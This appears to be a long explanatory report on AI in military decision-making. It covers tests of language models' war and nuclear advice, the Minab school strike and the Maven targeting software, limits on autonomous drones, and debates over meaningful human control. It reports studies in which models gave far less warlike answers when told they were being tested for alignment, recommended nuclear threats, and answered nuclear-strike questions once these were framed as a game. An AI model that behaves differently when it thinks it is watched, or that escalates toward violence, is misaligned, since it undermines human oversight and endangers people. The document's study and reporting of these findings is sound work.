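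In the crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but recommended no escalation in 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect bias or an accurate idea of North Korean strategy, and the test cannot show which.

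All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On about a third of the questions, at least two runs differed from the most common answer. A minister who asked once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite one.

A model's advice can depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two fictional nations compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

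The most recent test, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked each model to act as a national leader and rate its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half the trials, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model that it was being "tested for alignment with human values".

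That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to 0.06. The chance of success had the largest influence on the scores of 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 afterwards. This change came mainly from success and public support counting for less. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight the models gave to civilian lives.

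### What these games reveal about a real crisis

The experiments produced different results on how warlike the models are. Chupilkin's models gave war an average score of 21 out of 100 even without the extra sentence, while Payne's used nuclear weapons in most of their games. Part of the difference arises because Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, which gave the models repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of doing so on any turn would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models and the set-ups. Payne's models played out a continuing fight with a winner at the end, while Chupilkin's answered a single question about an unprovoked war.

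So none of these percentages estimates how often a model would recommend war in a real crisis. Models may recommend less violence than they would in a real crisis when something in the prompt suggests a safety test, and more when the prompt describes a game, where there is less reason to refuse and nobody dies. Drinkall cites a similar hypothesis about people, that abstract computer war games lead human players to escalate, even to nuclear use, because the games hide the human suffering.

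Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts by giving both the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' responses also shifted with changes to the scenario. The study used older models and included no nuclear options, so it needs repeating.

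The experiments are much better evidence of how sensitive the models' advice is to wording and repeated asking. If adding one sentence that changes no fact about the war shifts every model's average, or asking again often changes the advice, a staff cannot assume that a single answer is typical of what the model would recommend. This holds however realistic the simulated crisis is. Wording would vary far more in a real crisis than in any of these tests, and aides who already favour a particular option would introduce many of the changes.

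Armed forces have few established tests of this kind. The benchmarks developers usually report measure factual recall, reasoning and programming, which Drinkall considers poorly suited to military planning. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, shuffling the answer options, changing the countries and checking whether the options leave out answers a model would otherwise give. A military version would also need classified data, the exact model and instructions the staff uses, and human teams facing the same problems. Armed forces would have to rerun it whenever the supplier updated the model.

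### Models and the arguments among leaders

A leader deciding whether to use force usually relies on disagreement among advisers. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's committee at first leaned towards an air strike, but moved towards a naval blockade over several days of argument. According to Payne, its recorded discussions ran to 43 hours and 260,000 words. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words, three times as many, but none of it led to a concession.

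During the Cuban missile crisis, a language model would probably have listed a blockade among Kennedy's options within seconds. That could have helped, especially if none of his advisers had thought of it. But his committee also had to decide which risks to accept, and members changed their minds after hearing one another's objections. If each department had brought a paper written by the same model, their agreement would have seemed more meaningful than it was, because the papers would not have been independent.

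Variation between runs creates the opposite danger, that an aide can rerun a model until it supports the option the aide prefers. Suppose a model recommends an air strike one time in five. An aide who wants a strike and asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one paper that supports it, and can put that paper in the president's folder. Aides have always selected evidence for leaders, but they used to need an expert willing to sign it.

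The staff can reduce both problems by showing its working. It could ask the question 20 times, with the options in different orders and the key assumptions reversed, and report that 12 answers favoured a blockade, 5 an air strike and 3 further talks. The president would then see that the advice is less settled than any one of the papers makes it sound. The split would not mean a 60 per cent chance that the blockade is right, since all 20 answers come from the same software and the same intelligence. The staff could also have the model argue against whichever course the president prefers, a job that junior officials have good reasons to avoid.

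## The strike on the school in Minab, 28 February 2026

An entry in a target database can go unquestioned for years. On the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the building as part of the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

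The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Satellite images, video and missile fragments establish much of what happened on the ground. Accounts of what happened inside American headquarters come mostly from anonymous officials and are less certain.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

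An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

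The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, therefore still labelled the building a military target. Just Security reports that Central Command officers used that label to work out coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). If both dates are right, the military had a picture of a school and nobody recognised it. An analyst confirming that a base is still there may not look for signs of a school.

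### Fewer reviewers and less time

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the final preparations, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, gives the most detailed summary of it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives the same broad account but also relies on Bloomberg, so its agreement with Erfan adds little corroboration.

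The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, on the orders of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. With Maven, work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab.

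Reviewers probably looked at the target in the two days before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had examined. The Washington Post's sources said that the school building itself was on a target list, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reviewers normally go over such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that here.

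It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

These accounts suggest that the human and software checks may each have depended on the other. The image comparison was run only if a person noticed something odd and asked for it, while some staff expected the software to flag problems first. This is an inference from two sets of anonymous sources, but it would help explain how a building with a playground passed several reviews.

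### The missiles

American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 am local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, while Just Security puts the strike between about 10.00 and 10.45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. A second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed nearby. Bloomberg counted only two missiles on the school and its grounds. Satellite images of the wider cluster of buildings show at least seven explosions along a stretch of about 325 metres.

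The evidence suggests that Tomahawks, which are US Navy cruise missiles, hit the school. Video shows one hitting the naval base next door, experts matched photographed fragments to Tomahawk parts, and the US is the only country in the war known to use them. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in March that highly accurate guided weapons had hit the school and ruled out stray ones, so the missiles apparently hit where planners had aimed them.

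### How many people died

The highest figures come from Iranian state media and date from the first weeks. In March, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) also cited 168 reported deaths. Later counts are lower. Airwars (2026), which last updated its assessment in October, also reports at least 95 people wounded. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's total and an independent one. An Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, gives another state media figure.

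| Who gives the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Airwars | At least 157 | The vast majority | Airwars |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Most | Just Security |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media, early figure | At least 175 | Many | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

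The prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, 155 people in all, one fewer than the stated total. The Associated Press notes that there has been no final accounting. By any of these figures, the strike was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

### The dispute over AI's part

President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, and said on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks. But a US official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that something had struck the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

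On 11 March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Klare quotes that remark, but also writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That claim is hard to reconcile with a list that people had compiled over decades, unless software chose the first day's targets from the older list.

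A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people outright. They said intelligence staff had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed site already on file. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

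That is a good argument that software could have caught the mistake. But the software the military was using did not catch it, so that software may still be at fault.

Accounts also conflict over the role of the language model inside Maven. The Decoder repeats reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was only one part of Maven.

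Bloomberg's September account lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. This contradicts the March accounts less than it seems to, because the March sources were mainly explaining the origin of the false label, which people had created years earlier. Bloomberg's officials also explained why nobody caught it, and one reason was the expectation that Maven would flag bad data. So AI probably did not create the error, but staff may have relied on it for a check it was not doing.

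Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats the update as a fix for the gap that investigators found.

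The update is weak evidence of fault, because a company may sensibly add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause. But it undercuts any claim that Maven could not have performed such a check. If staff expected the check in February and Palantir had never promised it, someone should have told them. Nobody has published results showing how well the new feature works.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September, days before Bloomberg's account appeared. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the fault was in choosing the target, and the military used Maven at that stage.

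The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Rona (2026), a sympathetic reader, thinks in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Just Security had argued that a mistake based on old records would probably not meet the intent requirement for a war-crimes prosecution, and that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic.

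The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account of the strike. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that investigators began interviewing service members after an inquiry opened in March, and that a related intelligence review was delayed. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper conceded only that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

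Publication might still leave AI's role unclear, because the military may be unable to tell where it used AI, as was the case after its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

### What might have stopped the strike

Better data would have been the surest way to prevent the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the target list. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the target database, the strike would probably not have happened, regardless of how rushed the reviewers were or what Maven did. Newer satellite images might have helped less, since the older ones apparently already showed a playground.

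More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check sources outside the database, since the false entry had stayed there for years when nobody was in a hurry. In February staff did not know which building to check, so they would have had to search the web for all 1,000 of the first day's targets. At five minutes per target, that comes to about 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for 20 people, which seems feasible for fixed sites chosen well in advance.

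A shorter target list for the first day might also have helped by giving staff time to vet each site fully. But the building stood next to a naval base, so planners might have struck it later under the same false label.

A warning from the software would probably have worked if it had shown that public sources conflicted with the target data. Suppose a program compares 1,000 targets with public maps and business listings and flags 50 of them. Twenty reviewers could check them all in 75 minutes if each target took half an hour. A warning that gave only the age of the images would be easier to ignore. Target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so such warnings might appear on hundreds of targets, and staff would learn to click past them.

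Another reviewer would have helped if they had brought new evidence. Suppose each reviewer who studies fresh images has a 50 percent chance of spotting the school. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it one time in eight, but three who read only the database entry would miss it every time.

Civilian-harm specialists are more likely than most to look for fresh evidence, because their job is to find civilians. But the one remaining member of Central Command's team, working around the clock, would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten people would have had about 14 minutes per target, and more if they had started before the final days. So the cuts probably made the strike more likely, though nobody can show that the old team would have noticed the school.

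Some shortages were older than those cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled in February 2026. Filling the other seven would probably not have saved the school, because overseeing the Pentagon's use of AI is a different job from checking individual buildings.

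There may have been a last chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. The principal had time to phone parents before the next one, so the gap was probably minutes. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target in that time or whether the whole strike was programmed in advance. If it was programmed, a warning could have helped only before launch.

A force without AI might also have hit the school. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the hospital strike of 2015 and the Kabul strike of 2021, and blames the Pentagon. The comparison is fair, but AI may still have made an old weakness worse by speeding up work on the target list.

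### Why approval did not give control

None of these accounts suggests that software launched the missiles or that nobody approved the strike. But an approval gives someone control over an outcome only if the decision would change when the facts change. Although the building was a school, the officer apparently saw the same military label and coordinates that would have led to approval if it had still been a barracks. The officer had the authority to refuse but, as far as anyone has reported, had no reason to do so.

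The lawyers had the same problem. A naval base is a lawful target, and Just Security points out that a legal review based on the agency's outdated label would not have revealed the error. Just Security argues that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander shared the duty to verify the target. Sharing the duty may have made it easier for each to assume that someone else had checked.

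Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what staff already do. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. The military had evidence of the error at Minab almost immediately and could have searched the rest of its target list for similar entries, but no published account establishes whether it did. If one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets struck by early April had an equally outdated label, that would be 13 buildings.

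## Setting limits on weapons that select their own targets

At Minab, someone apparently approved a strike on a specific building, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't approve a specific target. The weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, the description of what it may hit. The officer doesn't know beforehand which object that will be, or exactly where and when the attack will happen. Control therefore has to come from limits the officer sets before launch and from someone's ability to watch the weapon and stop it.

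### What a commander can decide in advance

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. A force can restrict the weapon itself, control the place where it operates, or have people supervise it. They expect nearly every use to need all three.

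Suppose a commander sends autonomous drones to find the missile launcher. The commander could arm each drone with one small warhead and allow it to attack only launchers, only inside a square two kilometres on each side, and only for 20 minutes. A fail-safe could make a drone land or destroy itself if it left the square or ran out of time.

Restrictions on the type of target work best for things that only armed forces use. A target profile for tanks is safer than one for lorries, because civilians drive lorries too. But a profile describes how something looks to a sensor, while the laws of war protect people and objects according to what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders may look much the same to the sensor as they did a moment earlier. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people will probably always need a person to supervise or directly control them. For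 weapons aimed at objects, they accept that a force might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances.

Time limits matter because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. A road that was empty at launch may have a school bus on it an hour later.

A force can also try to keep civilians away. This is easier at sea or in the air, where it can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land it has fences and signs. Landmines are arguably the oldest autonomous weapons, and nobody can supervise one, so armies fenced and marked minefields instead. But civilians kept getting hurt, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

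These limits are meant to give the user "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do in a particular place. Boulanin and colleagues insist that careful work at an earlier stage cannot replace the user's own judgement about this. An engineer who wrote a good target profile two years ago could not have known the conditions in the town where someone launches the weapon today.

### How many wrongful attacks to expect

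A commander can estimate the effect of some of these limits with a simple formula:

expected wrongful attacks per weapon = similar-looking objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentification

"Similar-looking objects" are harmless things that the software might mistake for a target. Suppose there are 0.5 per square kilometre, each weapon searches 40 square kilometres, and the software misidentifies 2 per cent of the similar-looking objects it examines. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.5 × 40 × 0.02 = 0.4 per weapon, or 20 for 50 weapons that search separate areas. If each weapon searches only a tenth of that area (4 square kilometres), the total falls to 2.

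The calculation assumes that similar-looking objects are equally common everywhere, that the weapon examines each one once, and that the error rate is the same for all of them. It also assumes that each weapon carries enough munitions for every attack. But many drones can explode only once, which limits the damage. The last column below shows the totals for such drones if they search their whole area and find no real launcher.

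| Area per weapon | Chance of misidentification | 50 weapons with enough munitions | 50 weapons with one warhead each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² | 2% | 20 | 17 |
| 4 km² | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 40 km² | 30% | 300 | 50 |
| 4 km² | 30% | 30 | 26 |

The 30 per cent rows matter because the software is brittle, so a commander who believes its error rate is 2 per cent may be wrong. The commander does know how large the search area is and how many warheads are in the air. Limits on area and number therefore still work when the accuracy estimate is badly wrong, so they are more dependable than a promise that the software is good.

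A small search area makes it easier for moving targets to escape. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers half a kilometre a minute, so from the centre it could leave a circle of 4 square kilometres in just over two minutes and one of 40 square kilometres in about seven. In the earlier example, reconnaissance spotted a tank formation 20 minutes before the drones arrived. At the same speed, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of 314 square kilometres. A weapon that searched all of it would make about three wrongful attacks, so a force relying on old intelligence has to accept more mistakes or not launch.

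Weapons limited to a set area still need a time limit. If a drone circles over the same objects five times and its errors are independent on each pass, the chance of misidentifying a given object rises from 2 to nearly 10 per cent. The expected number of misidentified objects for the 50 weapons, if they have enough munitions, rises from 20 to 96. Extra passes add no risk if a particular lorry either always fools the software or never does. The actual risk is probably somewhere between these two cases.

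The formula also leaves out anyone standing near a correctly identified target.

### Watching the weapon and stopping it

To abort a wrongful attack, a supervisor needs a live picture, enough time to understand it, and a working link to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the delay is a minute, a supervisor can't stop a drone that dives ten seconds after finding a target.

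Supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. Fifty drones with one payload each would therefore need 101 people. An army that buys drones to save soldiers is unlikely to follow such a rule. If one person supervised all 50 drones, each would get 1.2 seconds of attention per minute on average.

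The enemy can end human supervision of a weapon by jamming its communications link. Boulanin and colleagues advise forces to plan for this and rely more on limits built into the weapon, such as a narrow target profile and a fail-safe. But it is hard to choose what the fail-safe should do. If a weapon aborts its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat all such weapons with a jammer, so armies at war have a strong reason to let it continue. Operators would then be unable to call off the attack just when something unexpected is happening.

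### Ukraine's drones and the last stretch of flight

The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by watching video over a radio link, which jamming can cut before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian developers responded with software that steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Valle (2026) reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that people still flew these drones manually to the target area.

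With this kind of guidance, the operator decides whether to attack and which vehicle to hit. The software only tracks the chosen vehicle and steers the drone into it, so under the Pentagon's categories the drone is semi-autonomous. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 1,000 metres in 36 seconds. A civilian could still walk up to the vehicle between the operator's decision and the strike, but not much else is likely to change.

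Such software makes drones much more effective. According to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, around 10 to 20 per cent of drones successfully engage their target without it, and 70 to 80 per cent do with it. An army would need one or two drones per success instead of five to ten. Bondar describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

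Those figures need to be read with care. CSIS adds that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone reached the target the operator picked, so hitting a farmer's van counts as a success if the operator picked it.

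Such drones were rare at the time. Breaking Defense (2025) put them at about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought. It also reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. A jammer can't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable limits range and can snag or break.

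Once software can finish an attack, each improvement lets the operator hand over control earlier. According to CSIS, the distance at which the software could recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes Bumblebee drones, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. A Ukrainian brigade said it was using them. Their software picks out a specific target from a stored database, locks on and steers the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

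Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reports that, according to Ukrainian soldiers, people still make the decision to attack. That may be true, but a pilot who locks onto one vehicle has decided much more about the target than someone who sends a drone to search a wood.

### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

In March 2025 Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). That appears to have changed by 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian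 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts think nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack. Operators had apparently programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where the software would find a propane tank to hit.

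This evidence comes mostly from one side in the war. But reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are good evidence that no operator could intervene. The claim that the software chose the final target depends mainly on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code.

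This attack was tightly limited by some of the measures that Boulanin and colleagues list. People had chosen one petrol station, the target profile reportedly covered propane tanks, and the drone could explode only once. But the station was in a city, nobody had kept civilians away, and the drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it off. It reportedly failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded there. The software therefore did not cause the deaths by mistaking something harmless for a target, and the formula for wrongful attacks would have given a count of zero. If the drone had worked as designed, it would have blown up a propane tank at the station. Limits on area and target type give civilians little protection when the people who set them choose a petrol station in a city.

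Avoiding detection may be another reason, besides jamming, to leave out the radio. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade early warning from conventional drone detectors. Many such detectors work by picking up radio signals, so leaving out the radio makes a drone harder to detect as well as impossible to recall.

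Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people directly supervised all existing autonomous weapons (apart, presumably, from mines). That may no longer be true. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but "autonomous guidance" can also mean only navigating without satellites, so the drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

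### Does a weapon resemble a trusted subordinate?

Commanders have always told subordinates to use their own judgement when out of contact. NATO armies call their version of this mission command, and define it as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The commander explains the operation's purpose, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when armies had become too fast and spread out for one headquarters to direct a battle. An autonomous drone addresses a similar problem, since its commander can't reach it in time either.

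If a general can trust a lieutenant to cross a river and act sensibly on the far side, it may seem inconsistent to object when the general sends a drone. People also make mistakes, disobey orders and break the law. A drone with a working navigation system may stay inside its search area more reliably than a frightened platoon.

The comparison fails first because a human subordinate can judge whether an attack still serves its purpose. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to destroy the launcher to keep it from firing on a bridge, but finds it abandoned beside a clinic. The lieutenant can see that it no longer threatens the bridge, and can leave it alone or ask for new orders. A drone would attack once it matched the launcher to its target profile. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a user who cannot intervene also loses the discretion not to shoot, including the choice to show mercy when the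 law would allow an attack. They think that programming a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not restore this discretion, because people surrender in ways that programmers haven't listed.

Boyd, who admired the German version of mission command, thought it depended on what superior and subordinate could leave unsaid. US Army doctrine similarly requires competence, mutual trust and shared understanding (Matei and Reed, 2025, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*). But a commander has to make every limit on a weapon's targets, area and time explicit, which is closer to the rigid, detailed orders that mission command was meant to replace. A future weapon might contain a language model that accepts a statement of purpose in ordinary words. However, language models' advice on war can change a great deal with the wording of a question, so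 the weapon might carry out different attacks for two commanders who meant the same thing.

The number of weapons running the same program also matters, because fifty copies may all mistake the same model of bus for a launcher on the same afternoon. Lieutenants have different habits, so fifty of them will usually make different mistakes.

Boyd also described mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and receives wide freedom in return. A lieutenant knows that abusing that freedom can lead to a court martial. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. A commander who launches a drone can give it as much freedom as a lieutenant, but still bears all the blame for what it does.

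## Competing accounts of meaningful human control

A commander can take the blame for an autonomous drone's attack without having had much control over it. Scholars and campaigners have argued since 2013 about how much control a person needs. Most call the standard "meaningful human control", but they disagree about who must have it, over what, and when.

### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to confusion in British policy. The government had told parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and needs a supervisor's approval before attacking. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without that approval, and "entirely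 legal" if the software assessed the legal principles properly.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argues that a bare promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets a weapon's mission. The group therefore asked for control that was meaningful, with at least three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and know why anyone or anything has suggested a particular target.
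- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The requirements for meaningful human control apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh thought. Others soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

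Article 36 also objected to the ministry's idea that proportionality was a difficult problem for a machine to "solve". No formula determines how many civilian deaths are excessive, so the law requires a person to make a moral judgement. The group added that obeying the law has value only if the person could have chosen to break it.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff, a scholar who later worked with Moyes, recalls that he privately called "meaningful human control" a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a ban. Some of the phrase's vagueness was therefore deliberate.

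### What a person must know and be able to do

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to define meaningful human control more precisely. They begin by claiming that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, without understanding what they are doing, is not really in control.

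Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the technology and the surroundings. Someone must act while that information is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time. People must also be accountable for what happens.

Predictability depends on where a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. A munition that behaves predictably over an empty desert may not do so over a market. "In time" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from another system instead of a person.

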